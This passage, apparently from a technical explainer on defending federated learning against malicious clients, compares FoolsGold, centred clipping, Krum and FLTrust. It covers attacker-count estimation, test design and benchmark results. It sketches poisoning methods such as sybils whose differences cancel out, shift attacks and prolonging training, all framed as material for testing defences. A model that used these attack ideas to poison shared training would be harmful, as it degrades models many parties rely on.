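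To cover the whole model, the server can draw 1,000 lists of random weights once and use them to turn every update into 1,000 weighted sums. These sums can be added up over rounds, and they preserve the cosine similarity between two histories to within about 0.03. But the server can no longer discount unimportant parameters, because it can't tell what each parameter contributed. Sybils could therefore disguise their similarity by adding differences in those parameters that cancel out when their updates are combined, which FoolsGold's filter is meant to prevent. The server also has to keep the random weights secret, or attackers could design differences that exploit them.

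Worker momentum moves the storage to the clients. Each has to keep 100 megabytes between rounds, which is trivial for a hospital but may not be for a phone. A client that deletes the app loses its momentum.

### Guessing the number of attackers

Krum, the trimmed mean and nearest-neighbour mixing need an estimate of the number of malicious clients, but FoolsGold does not. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the estimate is wrong. Let $f$ be the true number of malicious clients among $n$ clients, and $\hat f$ the estimate the operator uses to set the rule.

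If $\hat f$ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a trimmed mean over 25 clients drops the five highest and five lowest values, and six clients each send a value of 1,000,000. The trimmed mean keeps one of those six values, which shifts the average of the remaining 15 by more than 60,000.

If $\hat f$ is high enough, the rule works, but caution has a price. The worst-case squared error, relative to the spread of the honest updates, cannot be lower than

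$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

Chen and colleagues show that Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this bound, so no rule can improve on how the bound grows with $\hat f$. These are the bound's values for 25 clients.

| Rule set for | No attackers | 2 attackers | 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attackers | 0.09 | 0.10 | No guarantee |
| 5 attackers | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
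| 12 attackers | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.50 |

Setting the rule for 12 attackers when there are two makes the bound about 11 times higher than an exact estimate would, but it is still safer than setting the rule for two when there are five.

When only some clients participate in each round, the operator has to set the defence to tolerate more attackers than a typical round contains. For 150 clients with 15 malicious, Allouah and colleagues draw 26 per round and set the rule to tolerate 11 attackers, because a few draws will contain far more than average. A typical draw contains about three, for which the bound is 0.92 with the rule set to 11 and 0.15 with it set to three.

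Centred clipping has no setting for $\hat f$, but choosing its radius involves a similar guess. While attackers are a minority, it doesn't fail suddenly, because its error from a fixed radius, $k\tau/(n-k)$, grows gradually with the number of attackers $k$. A few attackers can still reduce accuracy, as those around the reference point did.

### What to test

An operator should first train with no attackers, once with the defence and once with a plain average. Every test under attack should also include a run with the plain average, because without it the operator can't tell whether a good result comes from the defence or from a weak attack.

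Overall accuracy can hide false positives, so a test should record the weight the defence gives each honest client, or whether it removes that client, as well as the accuracy on each class. Allouah and colleagues warn that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives. Clients with rare data therefore need particular attention, and the test should include at least one client that holds all the examples of some class.

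Tests should use an attacker who knows the defence. For FoolsGold, the attacks should include sybil updates whose differences cancel out, copies of an honest client, and sybils that monitor their own similarity. Centred clipping should be tested with shifts around the last aggregate, and a detector that predicts updates with an attack that never changes direction, such as PoisonedFL. If the server draws clients at random, the tests should also include shift-back. Shift attacks should run for as many rounds as real training.

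Each attack should run at several values of $\delta$, including some higher than the operator expects, and with clients' data ranging from separate classes to IID. The tests should cover combinations of these settings, because FoolsGold may resist 50% sybils when honest clients hold different classes but wrongly down-weight most honest clients when they hold the same ones.

Training time is also worth measuring, because sybils can prolong it. Many systems stop training when the updates become short or the error on held-out data stops falling. Fung and colleagues trained the MNIST classifier with ten honest clients and five sybils, and the sybils kept training going indefinitely. The sybils could also hide the attack by gradually reducing the poisoning, so that the attacker controlled when the model converged. Multi-Krum did not prevent the attack when set for two malicious clients, but did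 when set for more malicious clients than there were sybils. A fixed maximum number of rounds would at least limit how long the attack could last.

### What the 2025 benchmark found

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training method and data distribution, with all clients taking part in every round. The table gives average results for FoolsGold, centred clipping, plain averaging and FLTrust, which uses no history. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small clean dataset, weights each client by the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, and rescales every update to the length of the server's.

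| Test | Plain average | Centred clipping | FoolsGold | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered updates, MNIST accuracy | 62.4% | 66.8% | 70.3% | 92.0% |
| Tampered updates, CIFAR-10 accuracy | 57.2% | 61.9% | Did not run | 72.0% |
| Poisoned data, MNIST accuracy | 89.6% | 88.6% | 49.9% | 94.2% |
| Poisoned data, MNIST attack success | 76.7% | 74.1% | 47.9% | 18.8% |
| Poisoned data, CIFAR-10 accuracy | 64.2% | 68.7% | Did not run | 71.3% |
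| Poisoned data, CIFAR-10 attack success | 57.9% | 59.8% | Did not run | 46.3% |

Centred clipping helped a little against tampered updates and hardly at all against poisoned data. The second result fits its design, since a client that trains normally on mislabelled images often sends an update of ordinary length. Against tampered updates on MNIST, it beat the plain average by ten points when clients took several local steps on IID data, but by only two when they sent single gradients, and it gained nothing when those gradients came from non-IID data. The coordinate-wise median, which uses nothing from earlier rounds, averaged 72.5% on MNIST and 68.8% on CIFAR-10, better than centred clipping on both. It is unclear how much of this is due to the clipping radius, which Zhang and colleagues give only in their code.

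FoolsGold's results on IID data, as on non-IID data, depended on how clients trained. When clients sent single gradients, it reached 85.1% accuracy under tampered updates, against 71.2% for the plain average. When they took several local steps, it reached 73.4%, slightly below the plain average's 75.1%. An operator who tests with single gradients but deploys with local steps could therefore choose the wrong defence.

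FLTrust did best in both tests with tampered updates, so an operator who has a small, representative clean dataset may gain more from using it than from tracking clients' update histories. But against poisoned data on CIFAR-10, attack success was 46.3% with FLTrust and 8.6% with Multi-Krum.

The benchmark omits some of the tests an operator most needs. None of its 15 attacks exploits centred clipping's reference point or FoolsGold's similarity test, and the one attack tailored to a particular rule targets Krum. It uses only one level of non-IID data. Zhang and colleagues varied the malicious share, from 10% to 48%, for only four defences, which did not include FoolsGold or centred clipping. In that test, Krum lost about 35% of its accuracy against tampered updates, and FLTrust lost about 1%.

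They also combine accuracy and attack success into one score by dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy without an attack, then adding the share of attacks that fail. A perfect defence scores 2, and the best ones reached about 1.75 when clients took several local steps. A defence that halves accuracy but stops every attack scores 1.5, and so does one that keeps accuracy intact but stops only half of the attacks, so an operator should look at accuracy and attack success separately.

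Zhang and colleagues give three examples of federated learning in use: Google, Apple and WeBank, a Chinese online bank that applies it to credit rating for small businesses. They do not link any of these to FoolsGold or centred clipping. Zhang, Fung, Karimireddy and their colleagues all test on simulated clients and public datasets. An operator can get closer to real conditions by first running a defence in the background. The server computes and records the weights or removals each round, but trains with its existing rule. If the clients are known to be honest, as in a pilot among staff, every client that the defence would have penalised is a false positive.
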